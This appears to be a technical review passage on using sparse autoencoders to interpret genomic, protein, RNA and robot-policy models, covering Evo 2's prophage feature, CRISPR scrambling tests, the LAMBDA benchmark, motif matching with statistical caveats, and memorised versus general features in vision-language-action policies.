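Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on the residual stream after layer 26 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model. The SAE expands 4,096 coordinates into 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active for each base. Its training set was 1 billion activations, half from bacteria and archaea and half from 16 species whose cells have nuclei. Goodfire chose layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection.

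Brixi and colleagues named features with a method they call contrastive feature search. They start with an annotated concept, such as "intron", and compare every feature's activation inside and outside the regions with that label. The feature with the clearest difference becomes the candidate. In a blog post about the method, Mukherjee calls this "concept-first", in contrast to automated naming, which starts with a feature.

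The search for gene parts used the following score, where fᵢ is a feature's activation at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if the base has the label and 0 if not:

score = Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

The score is the activation inside the labelled region minus three times the activation outside it. A feature therefore scores above zero only if more than three quarters of its total activation falls inside the region. This favours precise features over ones that cover the whole region.

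Starting from concepts gives researchers labels from the beginning, so they can measure precision and recall. But the search always returns a best match among 32,768 features, even if it's a poor one, and it can't name a feature for something biologists haven't annotated. Annotations also contain errors, which may end up in the feature's name.

### Genes, proteins and mutations

The table lists the main features for which Brixi and colleagues give numbers. In humans and many other species, a gene consists of introns, which the cell cuts out of the gene's RNA copy, and exons, which it keeps. Alpha-helices and beta-sheets are common shapes within a folded protein. The frameshift feature comes from a separate SAE trained only on species whose cells have nuclei.

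| Feature | Name | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding region | Human genome annotation |
| f/28339 | Intron | Human genome annotation |
| f/1050 | Start of an exon | Human genome annotation |
| f/25666 | End of an exon | Human genome annotation |
| f/28741 | Alpha-helix | Predicted protein structures, *E. coli* |
| f/22326 | Beta-sheet | Predicted protein structures, *E. coli* |
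| f/24278 | Frameshift or early stop | Artificial mutations in human genes |
| f/19746 | Prophage | Software that detects viral DNA |

The researchers also found features for several kinds of RNA gene. Other features fire on short patterns resembling the binding sites of regulatory proteins, and the researchers matched these patterns to known motifs in a database.

The coding-region feature is one of the more convincing, because it also fires on genes in bacteria, where gene structure is quite different. The evidence for the exon-boundary features is weaker than it looks. The researchers searched for the exon-start feature using the first 50 bases of each exon as the target, then shortened the target to 25 bases when calculating precision and recall, because of where the feature fired. For exon ends, they shortened it from the last 50 bases to the last one. These changes describe each feature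 more accurately, but they also raise its score, because the researchers fitted the label to the feature.

The researchers then applied the gene features to the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. The features marked the exons and introns of one gene, PDK3. This is a mild test of generalisation, because it covers only one gene and the training data included the genome of a close relative, the African elephant. The exon positions used to check the result also came from the elephant.

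Brixi and colleagues selected the protein features by correlating each feature with the predicted shape of the protein that a gene encodes. Some amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are more common in helices than elsewhere, so a feature that responds to the codons for those amino acids would also correlate with helices. Comparing f/28741, the "alpha-helix" feature, with a count of those amino acids would show whether it responds to helices or only to the amino acids common in them.

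Some of the evidence comes from a benchmark of human annotations rather than selected examples. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* used this benchmark to test Evo 2's SAE features and found them more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations. In 26 of these, the F1 was above 0.7. Raw activations are a weak baseline, but an F1 above 0.7 on that many concepts is a good result even without the comparison.

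Matching a feature to an annotation establishes an association, and the wording of the Evo 2 abstract has moved closer to that claim. The preprint's abstract claims that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers instead to "representations associated with biological features".

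### How f/19746 became the prophage feature

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Some phages insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, and the cell copies this inserted DNA, called a prophage, whenever it divides. Many prophages lose genes and decay over time, so it can be hard to tell where one begins or whether a stretch of DNA is still a prophage.

To find a feature for prophages, Brixi and colleagues used geNomad, a program that detects viral DNA, to mark the prophages in 100 randomly selected genomes. They cut out stretches of 100,000 bases centred on the prophages and picked f/19746, the feature whose mean activation differed most between the prophage and the bacterial DNA on either side. Selecting on the mean difference favours strong features over consistent ones. A feature that fires at strength 3 on half of the prophages (mean 1.5) ranks above one that fires at strength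 1 on all of them.

The researchers compared the feature's activation in prophages with its activation in bacterial stretches of the same length from the same genomes, apparently using the same 100 genomes as in the search. In the well-studied bacterium *E. coli* K12, the feature fired preferentially on prophages listed in RefSeq, a public database with its own annotations. Outside the regions geNomad had marked, the three places where the feature fired most strongly contained genes often found in prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert DNA into a genome.

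Those three places could be prophages that geNomad missed, but other mobile elements (pieces of DNA that move within or between genomes) also carry integrases. "Mobile DNA" would explain these firings at least as well as "prophage". Comparing the feature's activation on prophages and on other known mobile elements would help decide between the two names.

### The CRISPR test

The most informative check used a CRISPR array, a part of the bacterial immune system. In an array, a short sequence repeats many times, with a different sequence, called a spacer, between each pair of repeats. The bacterium copies spacers from phages and other invaders and uses them to recognise those invaders later. The prophage feature fires on the spacers of an array in *E. coli*. Evo 2 may have memorised phage sequences and recognise these pieces of them, or it may identify spacers from the surrounding repeats.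 Brixi and colleagues scrambled different parts of the array to find out which.

| Repeats | Spacers | Effect on f/19746 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Fires on the spacers |
| Natural | Each one scrambled | Same pattern |
| One scrambled sequence used throughout | Natural | Stops firing on the first two spacers |
| A different scrambled sequence each time | Natural | Pattern disappears |

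The feature still fires when the spacers contain no phage DNA, and it stops when the repeats are removed, even though the phage DNA is still there. This rules out memorised spacer sequences as the explanation for this array. In the third row, the feature doesn't fire on the first two spacers but fires on later ones. Evo 2 processes DNA from left to right, so it can't detect that an unfamiliar sequence repeats until the sequence has appeared more than once, which would explain the delay. The feature also fires just after the array's last repeat, where another spacer would normally begin but none does.

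Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phages. Their results fit this, but they would also fit if the feature simply responds to any varied sequence between repeats. The paper lacks a test that scrambles the spacers and also replaces every repeat with the same scrambled sequence. If the feature still fired with no natural CRISPR or phage sequence present, it would be responding to the layout alone. Either way, the experiment covers only one array and is weak evidence of how the feature recognises a whole prophage, which is usually tens of thousands of bases long and has no such layout.

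### Candidates until tested on new data

Choosing a feature and then displaying it on the same genomes makes it look better than it is. It ranked above the other 32,767 partly because it fit chance patterns in those genomes that other genomes won't share. The problem is common in genomics, where a study may begin with thousands of features and a few hundred labelled regions.

In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) trained their own SAE on layer 26 of Evo 2. They gave it the DNA around structural variants (insertions or deletions of at least 50 bases) and looked for features that fired more on one kind of variant. One feature fired on deletions of Alu elements, short sequences that are very common in the human genome. Another fired almost only on the X chromosome, and a third fired only on insertions.

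The same counts are used to select such features and to name them, and some features will look specialised by chance. The researchers considered about 3,700 features that fired on more than five test variants. Suppose that half of the variants were insertions and that each feature fired on six variants at random. The chance that all six are insertions is 1 in 64, so about 58 features would appear to be pure insertion detectors. The real features may fire on far more than six variants, which would make such coincidences less likely. The Alu feature also has further support, because the median length of its variants, 319 bases, is about right for an Alu element. But without a second set of variants, it is hard to know which names would still fit on new data.

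Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used Goodfire's SAE to look for features that are more active around antibiotic-resistance genes. They selected and plotted the features on the same data, so they call the results "descriptive candidate associations". They scored their supervised probes on genomes kept out of training, so the probe results are better tested than the feature associations.

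Brixi and colleagues followed the stricter procedure for one feature, f/24278. They introduced frameshifts, early stop signals and milder mutations into human genes. A frameshift adds or removes bases so that the cell reads every later codon from the wrong starting point. The researchers used 100 locations to find features that responded only to frameshifts and early stop signals, then measured the chosen feature's precision and recall on 500 other sequences. This comparison is also cleaner than one between prophages and bacterial DNA, which differ in many ways, because each mutated sequence differs from the original only at the mutation.

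### The LAMBDA benchmark

The prophage feature was tested on new data from another group. *LAMBDA* (LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) compared how well DNA language models distinguish phage DNA from bacterial DNA. The hardest task in the benchmark is to find 386 expert-marked prophages in 80 whole bacterial genomes from 47 species. These labels come from published collections, not from geNomad, so they don't simply repeat the labels used to select the feature.

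The researchers ran Evo 2 and Goodfire's SAE on all 80 genomes and recorded the activations of feature f/19746. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy background or fired sparsely in places unrelated to prophages. For comparison, they used labelled examples to train a small neural network that classifies pieces of DNA as phage or bacterial from Evo 2's activations. The feature's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) averaged 0.636 over the genomes, and the classifier's averaged 0.680.

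The MCC measures agreement between yes-or-no predictions and labels. Write TP and FP for the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN for the numbers of true and false negatives. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, random guessing gives about 0, and a detector that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. Suppose a genome has 1,000 stretches, 50 of which are prophage, and a detector flags 50 stretches. If 35 of those are correct, it has 15 false positives, 15 false negatives and 935 true negatives, and its MCC is 0.68. With 33 correct, the MCC is 0.64. Accuracy would be about 97% in both cases, and a detector that never flags anything would still have 95%. The MCC is more useful than accuracy here because most of a bacterial genome isn't prophage.

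In this example, the gap between the feature and the classifier is two stretches out of 50, which is a good result for a single feature against a network trained for the task. The feature also scores higher than some purpose-built prophage detectors, such as PhiSpy (0.585) and VirSorter2 (0.387). The name "prophage" therefore still fits the feature on new genomes and with labels from other sources, at least on average.

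The problem that Lindsey and colleagues describe can't be seen in the average. A feature with an MCC of 0.90 on half of the genomes and 0.37 on the other half would also average about 0.64. Someone scanning a newly sequenced bacterium would need to know which half it belongs to, and they can't learn that from the average. The best tool in the comparison was geNomad, with an MCC of 0.794. Since the feature was selected using geNomad's labels, it is so far a less reliable version of an existing program.

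Both scores also depend on how the researchers processed the signal after running Evo 2. They rescaled it for each genome, smoothed it, merged nearby detections and dropped short ones, which raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They tuned the settings separately for each model but don't say in the main text which genomes they used. If they tuned on the 80 test genomes, both scores are somewhat too high, and a difference of 0.044 could partly reflect how well the tuning suited each method.

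The expert labels are also incomplete. The benchmark's models flagged 305 regions that the experts hadn't marked. The researchers examined these by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others had only weak phage signals or resembled other mobile elements. Some apparent false positives are therefore probably correct, while others suggest that "mobile DNA" is the better name for the feature.

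### Why the feature fails on some genomes

Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the uneven results. Evo 2's training data may have included too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the prophage signal may be spread over several interacting units, including f/19746.

Another of their results is relevant to the second explanation. On an easier task, classifying equal numbers of isolated phage and bacterial DNA pieces, a linear classifier on Evo 2's activations reached an MCC of 0.951, and a nonlinear one reached 0.944. A linear classifier uses a single direction, so one direction is enough for these pieces. They were easier to classify because the researchers had removed bacterial genomes with recognisable phage sequences, which excluded many of the ambiguous cases. The SAE may still have failed to learn the best direction, or may have split the concept across several features,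 as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. Searching for features that fire on the prophages f/19746 misses would test this directly.

The noisy background might instead come from differences between species. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that the model represents how closely species are related as distances along a curved surface in its activation space. If the prophage direction overlaps with that surface, the feature's baseline would vary from species to species. This is speculative, but comparing the baseline in closely and distantly related bacteria that have no prophages could help test it.

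The 0.044 gap is between one feature and a classifier that can use all of the activations, so it doesn't show which of these explanations is right or how much the SAE as a whole has lost. Measuring that loss would require training the same classifier on all 32,768 features.

### What steering would look like in DNA

The CRISPR and frameshift experiments change the DNA and measure the feature's activation, so they show what activates the feature but not how it affects Evo 2's predictions. The preprint mentions steering only as future work. Goodfire reports "early signs of life" in using features to design protein structures, but gives no figures and says that steering Evo 2 is considerably more complex than steering a language model. The page for Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, an online tool for browsing the features, also claims that features can control which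 DNA the model generates. Neither source reports a test of whether a feature's name is accurate.

The exon-end feature, f/25666, would be convenient to test first because it fires on the last base of an exon, before the model has processed any of the intron, and human introns nearly always begin with GT. If the feature's name is right, setting it to zero there should lower the probability Evo 2 assigns to G as the next base. Removing an equally active feature at the same position would serve as the control. This is the same kind of test as removing the apostrophe feature and checking that the predicted probability of "s" falls.

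One could remove f/19746 while Evo 2 processes a known prophage and measure how much worse its predictions become. Removing the feature in the neighbouring bacterial DNA would be a weak control, because it is mostly off there. A better control would remove other features that are equally active inside the same prophage. The test should also include genomes where f/19746 fired poorly in LAMBDA. If Evo 2's predictions there don't depend on the feature, the model must be handling those prophages in some other way.

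The reverse test would give Evo 2 ordinary bacterial DNA, raise the feature and let the model continue the sequence. The result would need to be checked with software, because people can't recognize a prophage by reading bases the way they could recognize successful steering when Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Using geNomad alone would be a poor check because its labels were used to select the feature. Many detection programs also rely on indirect clues, such as short genes and the proportion of G and C, which steering might change without producing a working phage. A stricter criterion would be whether the new DNA contains more complete genes for the head and tail of a virus than DNA generated with equally strong steering in a random direction.

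## Matching features to known DNA motifs: Borzoi and HyenaDNA

A prophage can be tens of thousands of bases long and has no fixed sequence. Many features of DNA models, however, seem to respond to patterns of 20 bases or fewer, which public databases describe numerically. A program can compare every feature in a dictionary with every pattern in a database. This lets researchers name hundreds of features without inspecting each one, but it also makes it easy to find matches that mean very little.

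### Transcription factors and their motifs

A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of nearby genes. Each factor attaches most strongly to a particular short pattern, called its motif, but can also attach to some variations of it. Biologists describe the motif with a position weight matrix (PWM), which scores each base at each position.

They build one by lining up known binding sites and calculating how often each base occurs at each position. The table gives invented frequencies for a four-base motif.

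| Base | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| T | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The matrix compares each frequency p with the frequency expected by chance, here 0.25 for every base:

weight = log₂(p / 0.25)

A frequency of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, 0.25 gives 0 and 0.125 gives −1. The score of a piece of DNA is the sum of its weights. GATA, the best match, scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. GATG scores 3, CATA scores 2, and CCGC scores −4. A program can slide the matrix along a genome and mark a predicted site wherever the score passes a cut-off. It also has to check the opposite strand, where A pairs with T, C pairs with G and the reading direction is reversed. A GATA on that strand appears as TATC on the first.

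Real motifs are usually longer. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives lengths of 6 to 21 bases for 268 factors, with a median of 12. The shortest motifs often occur by chance. In random DNA, a given six-base sequence would occur about once every 4,096 bases, or roughly 730,000 times in the 3 billion bases of a human-sized genome. A factor binds only some of the places that contain its motif, partly because cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed.

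### Borzoi

The Borzoi model takes a DNA sequence and predicts measurements of gene activity, such as how much RNA cells make from each part of it. Its early layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small sets of weights, called filters, along the sequence. A filter in the first layer multiplies and adds as a position weight matrix (PWM) does, so motifs are an obvious thing to look for there.

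*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes TopK SAEs trained on these early layers. The researchers found features for transcription-factor motifs and the motifs of RNA-binding proteins, which attach to a gene's RNA copy and affect what happens to it. Other features matched transposable elements, sequences that have spread to many places in the genome.

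To match features to known motifs, the researchers used the MEME suite, a collection of programs for motif analysis. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many sequences and collect the stretches where a feature fires strongly.
2. Line up these stretches, find the pattern they share and write it as a PWM.
3. Compare this PWM with every PWM in a database of known motifs.
4. Keep the matches that a random pattern would rarely achieve.

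The paper's abstract reports "hundreds of significant" PWMs that link features to known binding sites, but gives no exact count or cut-off for significance, which makes the result hard to judge. Several features can match the same motif, so hundreds of PWMs may cover far fewer factors. Hundreds of matches would also be more impressive from a dictionary of 1,000 features than from one of 50,000.

The cut-off matters because step 3 involves so many comparisons. *WTKO-CNN* (2026), a study of a small convolutional network, counts a match as significant at p < 0.05, meaning that a random pattern would match as well less than 5% of the time. If this cut-off is applied to each comparison separately, a meaningless pattern compared with 800 known motifs will match about 40 of them. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the cut-off by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 features and 800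 motifs, it would require a p-value below about 0.00000006. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* uses this correction to test for features specific to a cellular context, rather than for motif matches, and still finds 57 such features in an early layer and 215 in a late one.

*WTKO-CNN* found its motif matches in the 64 filters of the network's first layer, without an SAE, so matching known motifs is not by itself a reason to use one. A better reason is that networks tend to spread one motif over several filters and layers, and an SAE might collect the pieces in a single feature. A direct test would put Borzoi's own filters through the same procedure with the same cut-off, then count how many different motifs each method recovers.

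Transposable elements can also lead to misleading feature names. Copies of an element often resemble one another over hundreds of bases. If a feature fires on one part of the element, the sequences collected for it will be nearly identical and give a very sharp PWM, which may well resemble some factor's motif. The feature would then get that factor's name even though it detects a repeated sequence. The Borzoi study treats transposable elements as a separate category, which should catch the most obvious cases.

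### HyenaDNA

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) compares features with labelled positions in the genome instead of comparing two PWMs. Guan, He and Zhang trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on activations from the third layer of a small version of HyenaDNA, a language model trained to predict the next base in the human genome. The SAE expanded 256 coordinates into 8,192 features.

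To make the labels, they took binding sites on chromosome 14 from JASPAR, an open database of motifs, filtered them by frequency and p-value, and marked each base as inside or outside a site. They counted a feature as on if its value was above 0.15.

Some features respond to only one of the four bases, such as f/357, which fires on the cytosines (C) throughout a 500-base stretch. This is weak evidence that the model has learned anything, because HyenaDNA reads one base at a time and the feature may just copy the input. The more interesting features match the motifs of three transcription factors, two from the C2H2 zinc finger class and one from the MADS-box class. Guan and colleagues plot the precision, recall and F1 of these features. They give no numbers in the text, but describe the precision as relatively high and the recall as variable.

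Whether a feature's precision is high depends on how much of the DNA lies in binding sites. Suppose a sequence has 1,000,000 bases, and 10,000 of them lie in binding sites for some factor. A feature fires on 2,000 bases, and 1,200 of these are in the sites.

- Precision is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60.
- Recall is 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.12.
- F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.12 / (0.60 + 0.12) = 0.20.

A feature that fired at random would have a precision of 0.01, the base rate, so this feature's precision is sixty times what chance would give. If the sites covered 300,000 bases, the same precision would be only twice the base rate. In the original example, the F1 is only 0.20 because recall is low, but each firing is still very informative about where the sites are.

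Base rates differ between factors even if their sites are equally common, because some motifs are longer than others. Han and Kim make this point about attribution methods, which score how much each base contributes to a prediction. Researchers often judge these methods by how much the highest-scoring stretch overlaps a known motif. For a motif of L bases in a window of N, the overlap expected by chance is L / (N − L + 1). In a 512-base window, this ranges from 1.2% for the shortest motifs to 4.3% for the longest, so the same overlap can be more than three times as high relative to chance for one factor as for another.

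Recall can also be low because it is counted in bases rather than sites. The 10,000 bases in the example might be 1,000 sites of ten bases each. HyenaDNA processes DNA from left to right, so it can't recognise a site from its first base or two. A feature that fires only on the last base of each site would find all 1,000 sites, but its recall would be 0.10. Counting sites as well as bases would distinguish this feature from one that misses most of the sites.

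Guan and colleagues conclude that even small models capture the binding specificity of transcription factors, but their labels are JASPAR sites from genome browsers, which a program predicts by scanning the genome with position weight matrices (PWMs). Even perfect precision and recall on these labels would show only that the feature responds to the same sequences as the PWM, not that any protein binds there.

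### Choosing the best of thousands

With 8,192 features and 300 motifs, there are about 2.5 million pairs to compare, and a few will match well by chance. Suppose that the sites for each motif cover 1% of the bases, and that each feature fires on 20 bases at random. The chance that at least three of a feature's 20 firings fall in the sites for a given motif is about 1 in 1,000, so we would expect this for about eight of the 8,192 features. Across all 300 motifs, we would expect about 100 pairs with at least four hits and three pairs with at least five. A researcher who reported the best of these pairs would report a precision of 25%, 25 times the base rate, for features that had no connection with their motifs.

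On new DNA, the precision of these features would fall to about 1%. To avoid inflated scores, researchers can choose each motif's feature and firing threshold on one chromosome, then measure precision and recall on another. Guan and colleagues describe an evaluation on chromosome 14 only, so selection may have inflated their scores. The effect is probably small for features that fire thousands of times, like the one in the worked example, and large for those that rarely fire.

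Testing on new DNA doesn't rule out a feature that matches the motif for a systematic but wrong reason. A feature that responds to any GC-rich stretch will fire on GC-rich motifs more often than the base rate on every chromosome. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, trained TopK SAEs on two other DNA language models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2. Simple matching to PWMs produced hundreds of spurious transcription-factor features, which Ali traces to GC content and repetitive elements. Ali instead compares DNA of matched composition and accounts for where the factor binds.

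Sequence composition is a serious rival explanation because DNA models can do well on many tasks without using motifs. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) reports an experiment that shuffled sequences while keeping the count of every six-base string the same. For a classifier trained on HyenaDNA's activations, the average Matthews correlation coefficient fell by 0.063 on the shuffled sequences, but by only 0.030 after the classifier was retrained. HyenaDNA's activations therefore depend on the order of the bases, but on average the tasks needed little of that information. The shuffle can leave very short motifs intact, so the drop may understate the role of motifs.

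Han and Kim found a more extreme case when they fine-tuned HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 to recognise the binding sites of individual transcription factors. For TBP, which binds the TATA box sequence, random DNA scored 0.98 on average, while real binding sites scored 0.75. Both models were more than 90% accurate on the ordinary test data. A feature taken from such a classifier could predict the labels very well and have nothing to do with the TATA box.

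### Motif, binding and unnamed features

"Contains the motif" is a reasonable name for a feature that passes the tests for chance and composition, but "bound by the factor" needs further evidence. Ali looked for that evidence by removing features one at a time while the model ran and measuring how its predictions changed. In each of the six combinations of three factors and two models, between 7 and 14 of the 15 features tested had the expected effect. The same procedure found no detectable effect with scrambled binding labels or randomly selected features. These controls are good, though in the weakest case more than half of the candidate features failed.

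Ali concludes that the features represent binding in specific cell types, not just the presence of a motif. But the models' only input is DNA, which is nearly identical in all of a person's cells, so they can represent binding only through differences in sequence, such as the motifs of other proteins near the site. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions* reports that genomic models frequently rely on broad combinations of motifs to predict where a factor binds. A feature that predicts the binding of GATA1, one of Ali's three factors, might therefore respond to the motif of a partner protein instead. Replacing each of the two motifs separately in the same sequence would show which one the feature depends on.

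Features that match nothing in the database are harder to interpret. Such a feature might be noise from the SAE's training, a real pattern that biologists haven't described, or the result of contaminated data. *Decode-gLM*, a study of Nucleotide Transformer, found that the model represented an enhancer (a sequence that raises gene activity) from the virus CMV, although the training data excluded viral genomes. The study traced this to contamination in the reference databases. The enhancer could be identified because it is well known, but a more obscure piece of contaminating DNA might have looked like new biology.

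Changing one base at a time is a useful first test of a feature that matches no known motif. If the feature detects a short pattern, changes inside a small window should lower its activation, and changes elsewhere should have little effect. Effects spread across the sequence would suggest that the feature reflects base composition or noise. A feature that passes would be a good candidate for a laboratory experiment, but the pattern might still be an artefact of the data.

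The SAE's training data may also explain why a known motif has no feature. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, for Evo 2, training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved its recovery of human genomic elements. The HyenaDNA dictionary was trained only on human DNA, so different training data might have given it features for more motifs. Feature labels also depend on the choice of layer. *Hidden State Genomics* examined all 24 layers of a version of Nucleotide Transformer and found that labels based on correlation were inconsistent from layer to layer.

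### Proteins and RNA

Protein researchers have addressed chance matches more explicitly. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an SAE with 40,960 features on ESM2, a protein language model. They compared the features with experimentally verified protein motifs, such as sites where one protein docks with another. They excluded motifs with fewer than 20 labelled amino acids because, with so many features, some would match these by chance.

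MotifAE adds a term to the SAE loss that encourages a feature to have similar values on nearby amino acids. For each of the 270 remaining motifs, Hou and colleagues took the feature with the best AUROC. The median was 0.88 for MotifAE and 0.80 for a standard SAE. Picking the best feature raises both numbers, so the difference is more informative than either one. Some of that difference may arise because the labels cover runs of neighbouring amino acids and MotifAE's extra term favours features that fire in runs, whether or not they recognise the motif better.

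One MotifAE feature, f27416, matched 17 different motifs with an AUROC above 0.9, all at the same end of the protein, the C-terminus. The feature was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it doesn't simply detect the C-terminus. Someone who looked only at its best match would have named it after a single motif. Researchers working on DNA could catch the same mistake by comparing each feature with all the motifs in the database, including those it should not match.

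In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of RiNALMo, a language model for RNA, and had GPT-5 write a description and a short label for each feature. They gave GPT-5 statistics about the feature, examples of where it fired and a list of well-known RNA motifs. The examples included the structure of the folded RNA, such as stems, where two stretches of bases pair up, and hairpin loops, where the strand turns back on itself.

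The labels combine sequence and structure. Feature 2053 was labelled "Poly-G" in a "stem helix" because it fires on runs of G and about 55% of its firings are in stems. But that percentage, like precision, is hard to interpret without a base rate. If half of all the bases in the data are in stems, a feature that ignores structure would still have about half its firings there. The structural label is more convincing for feature 10217, labelled as U-rich and in hairpin loops, since nearly all of its firings are in loops.

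Kim and Nam reviewed only some of the labels by hand. They call the work exploratory and say it doesn't establish that the features correspond to definite biological concepts. A stronger test would score each label by how well it predicts when the feature fires on new sequences, as Cunningham and colleagues did for text. For feature 2053, those sequences should include both runs of G outside stems and stems without runs of G.

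## Robot policies: features that generalise and features that memorise

Researchers can check a feature name such as "hairpin loop" against positions in a sequence. But "gripper about to close" refers to a moment in a movement, so they have to check both when the feature fires and what the robot's cameras show then.

### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a program that repeatedly computes the robot's next movement, using camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks.

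Much of the SAE research on robots uses a VLA called π0.5, which has two parts. The backbone is a vision-language model, PaliGemma, that processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's activations and produces the movements. In the steering experiments below, the two parts work in a loop:

1. The backbone processes the latest camera images, each split into 256 tokens, together with the instruction.
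2. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plan of 50 small movements.
3. The robot carries out the first five movements.
4. The cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

OpenVLA, another common subject, has no separate action expert. Its language model outputs one movement at a time as seven tokens, each taking one of 256 values.

An episode is one attempt at a task, and a timestep is one step in that attempt. Every movement changes the robot's next camera images, so a small change inside the model can grow into a failure or disappear as the policy corrects itself. Removing the apostrophe feature from a language model visibly affects the next token, but with a robot, the researcher may have to wait until the end of the episode to see whether an intervention mattered.

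### Four statistics for each feature

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. They averaged the activations of all the tokens at each timestep, so each SAE received one list of numbers per timestep. On their project page, they argue that the timestep is the natural unit for robot data. For the π0.5 backbone, they used a dictionary of 2,048 features, the same as the number of coordinates in the SAE's input, because larger dictionaries had many more dead features.

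The study covers two versions of π0.5. One was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tabletop tasks in about 20 scenes. The other was trained on DROID, a dataset of recordings of real robot arms. The analysis used 2,000 DROID episodes, which cover 1,545 tasks.

They describe each feature's firing pattern with four numbers:

- Episode coverage (c) is the share of episodes in which the feature fires.
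- Onset count (o) is the average number of times it switches on in an episode.
- Activation size (a) is its average strength while it is on.
- Relative run length (r) is the length of a typical unbroken run of firing, as a share of the episode.

Feature F1129 fires when the robot first grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it fires twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. It fires in over 99% of LIBERO episodes, across different scenes and objects. Swann and colleagues call such a feature general. A memorised feature typically stays on through most of an episode but appears in only a few episodes, often ones that share a scene.

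To sort thousands of features, the researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorised ones by hand and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. For LIBERO, it is

z = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A feature counts as general if this probability is above 0.5. When the researchers left out one labelled feature at a time and predicted its label from the rest, the LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and a separate DROID classifier got 29. This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers excluded ambiguous features and had consulted some of the same statistics when they assigned the labels. The classifiers therefore mostly reproduce the researchers' labelling rule, and only on clear cases.

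### Interpretable and memorised

Swann and colleagues also sampled 20 features at random from each of six layers and judged 95 of the 120 to be interpretable. The table gives the results for three of the layers. The classifier covered every live feature, not just the sampled ones.

| Model and data | Layer | Interpretable, of 20 sampled | Classed as general | Classed as memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
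| π0.5, LIBERO | 5 | 18 | 32 | 2,012 (98.4%) |
| π0.5, DROID | 5 | 17 | 104 | 1,942 (94.9%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1,767 (99.5%) |

These results are compatible because the researchers counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. A feature for "the scene with the chessboard in the office" qualifies, even if it is useless anywhere else. At the rate in the first row, 20 randomly sampled features would include 0.3 general ones on average, so nearly all of the 18 interpretable features among the 20 sampled were probably memorised. A high share of interpretable features therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned reusable skills.

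But the percentages depend heavily on the classifier. Feature F1939 fires once at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, and appears to represent the robot's home position. Its statistics are o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, which give z = −1.02 and a 0.27 probability of being general. The classifier therefore classifies it as memorised, though Swann and colleagues consider it general. Even if it fired in every episode, the probability would rise only to 0.37, because the LIBERO classifier effectively requires more than one onset per episode.

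The DROID classifier weights the statistics differently, so it would give the same four numbers a probability of 0.64 and classify the feature as general. Swann and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that larger and more varied training data produce a greater share of general features. This is plausible, but part of the difference between 98% and 95% may come from using two different classifiers.

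In DROID, feature F1381 fires when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, plastic or paper. It fires in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, a recall of 86%. It also fires in 336 others, including ones where the robot has to open a pot. Its precision by episode is between 26%, if none of those 336 involve lids, and 100%, if all of them do. The classifier labels this feature as memorised too, because lids are uncommon in the data and the feature stays on for nearly the whole episode.

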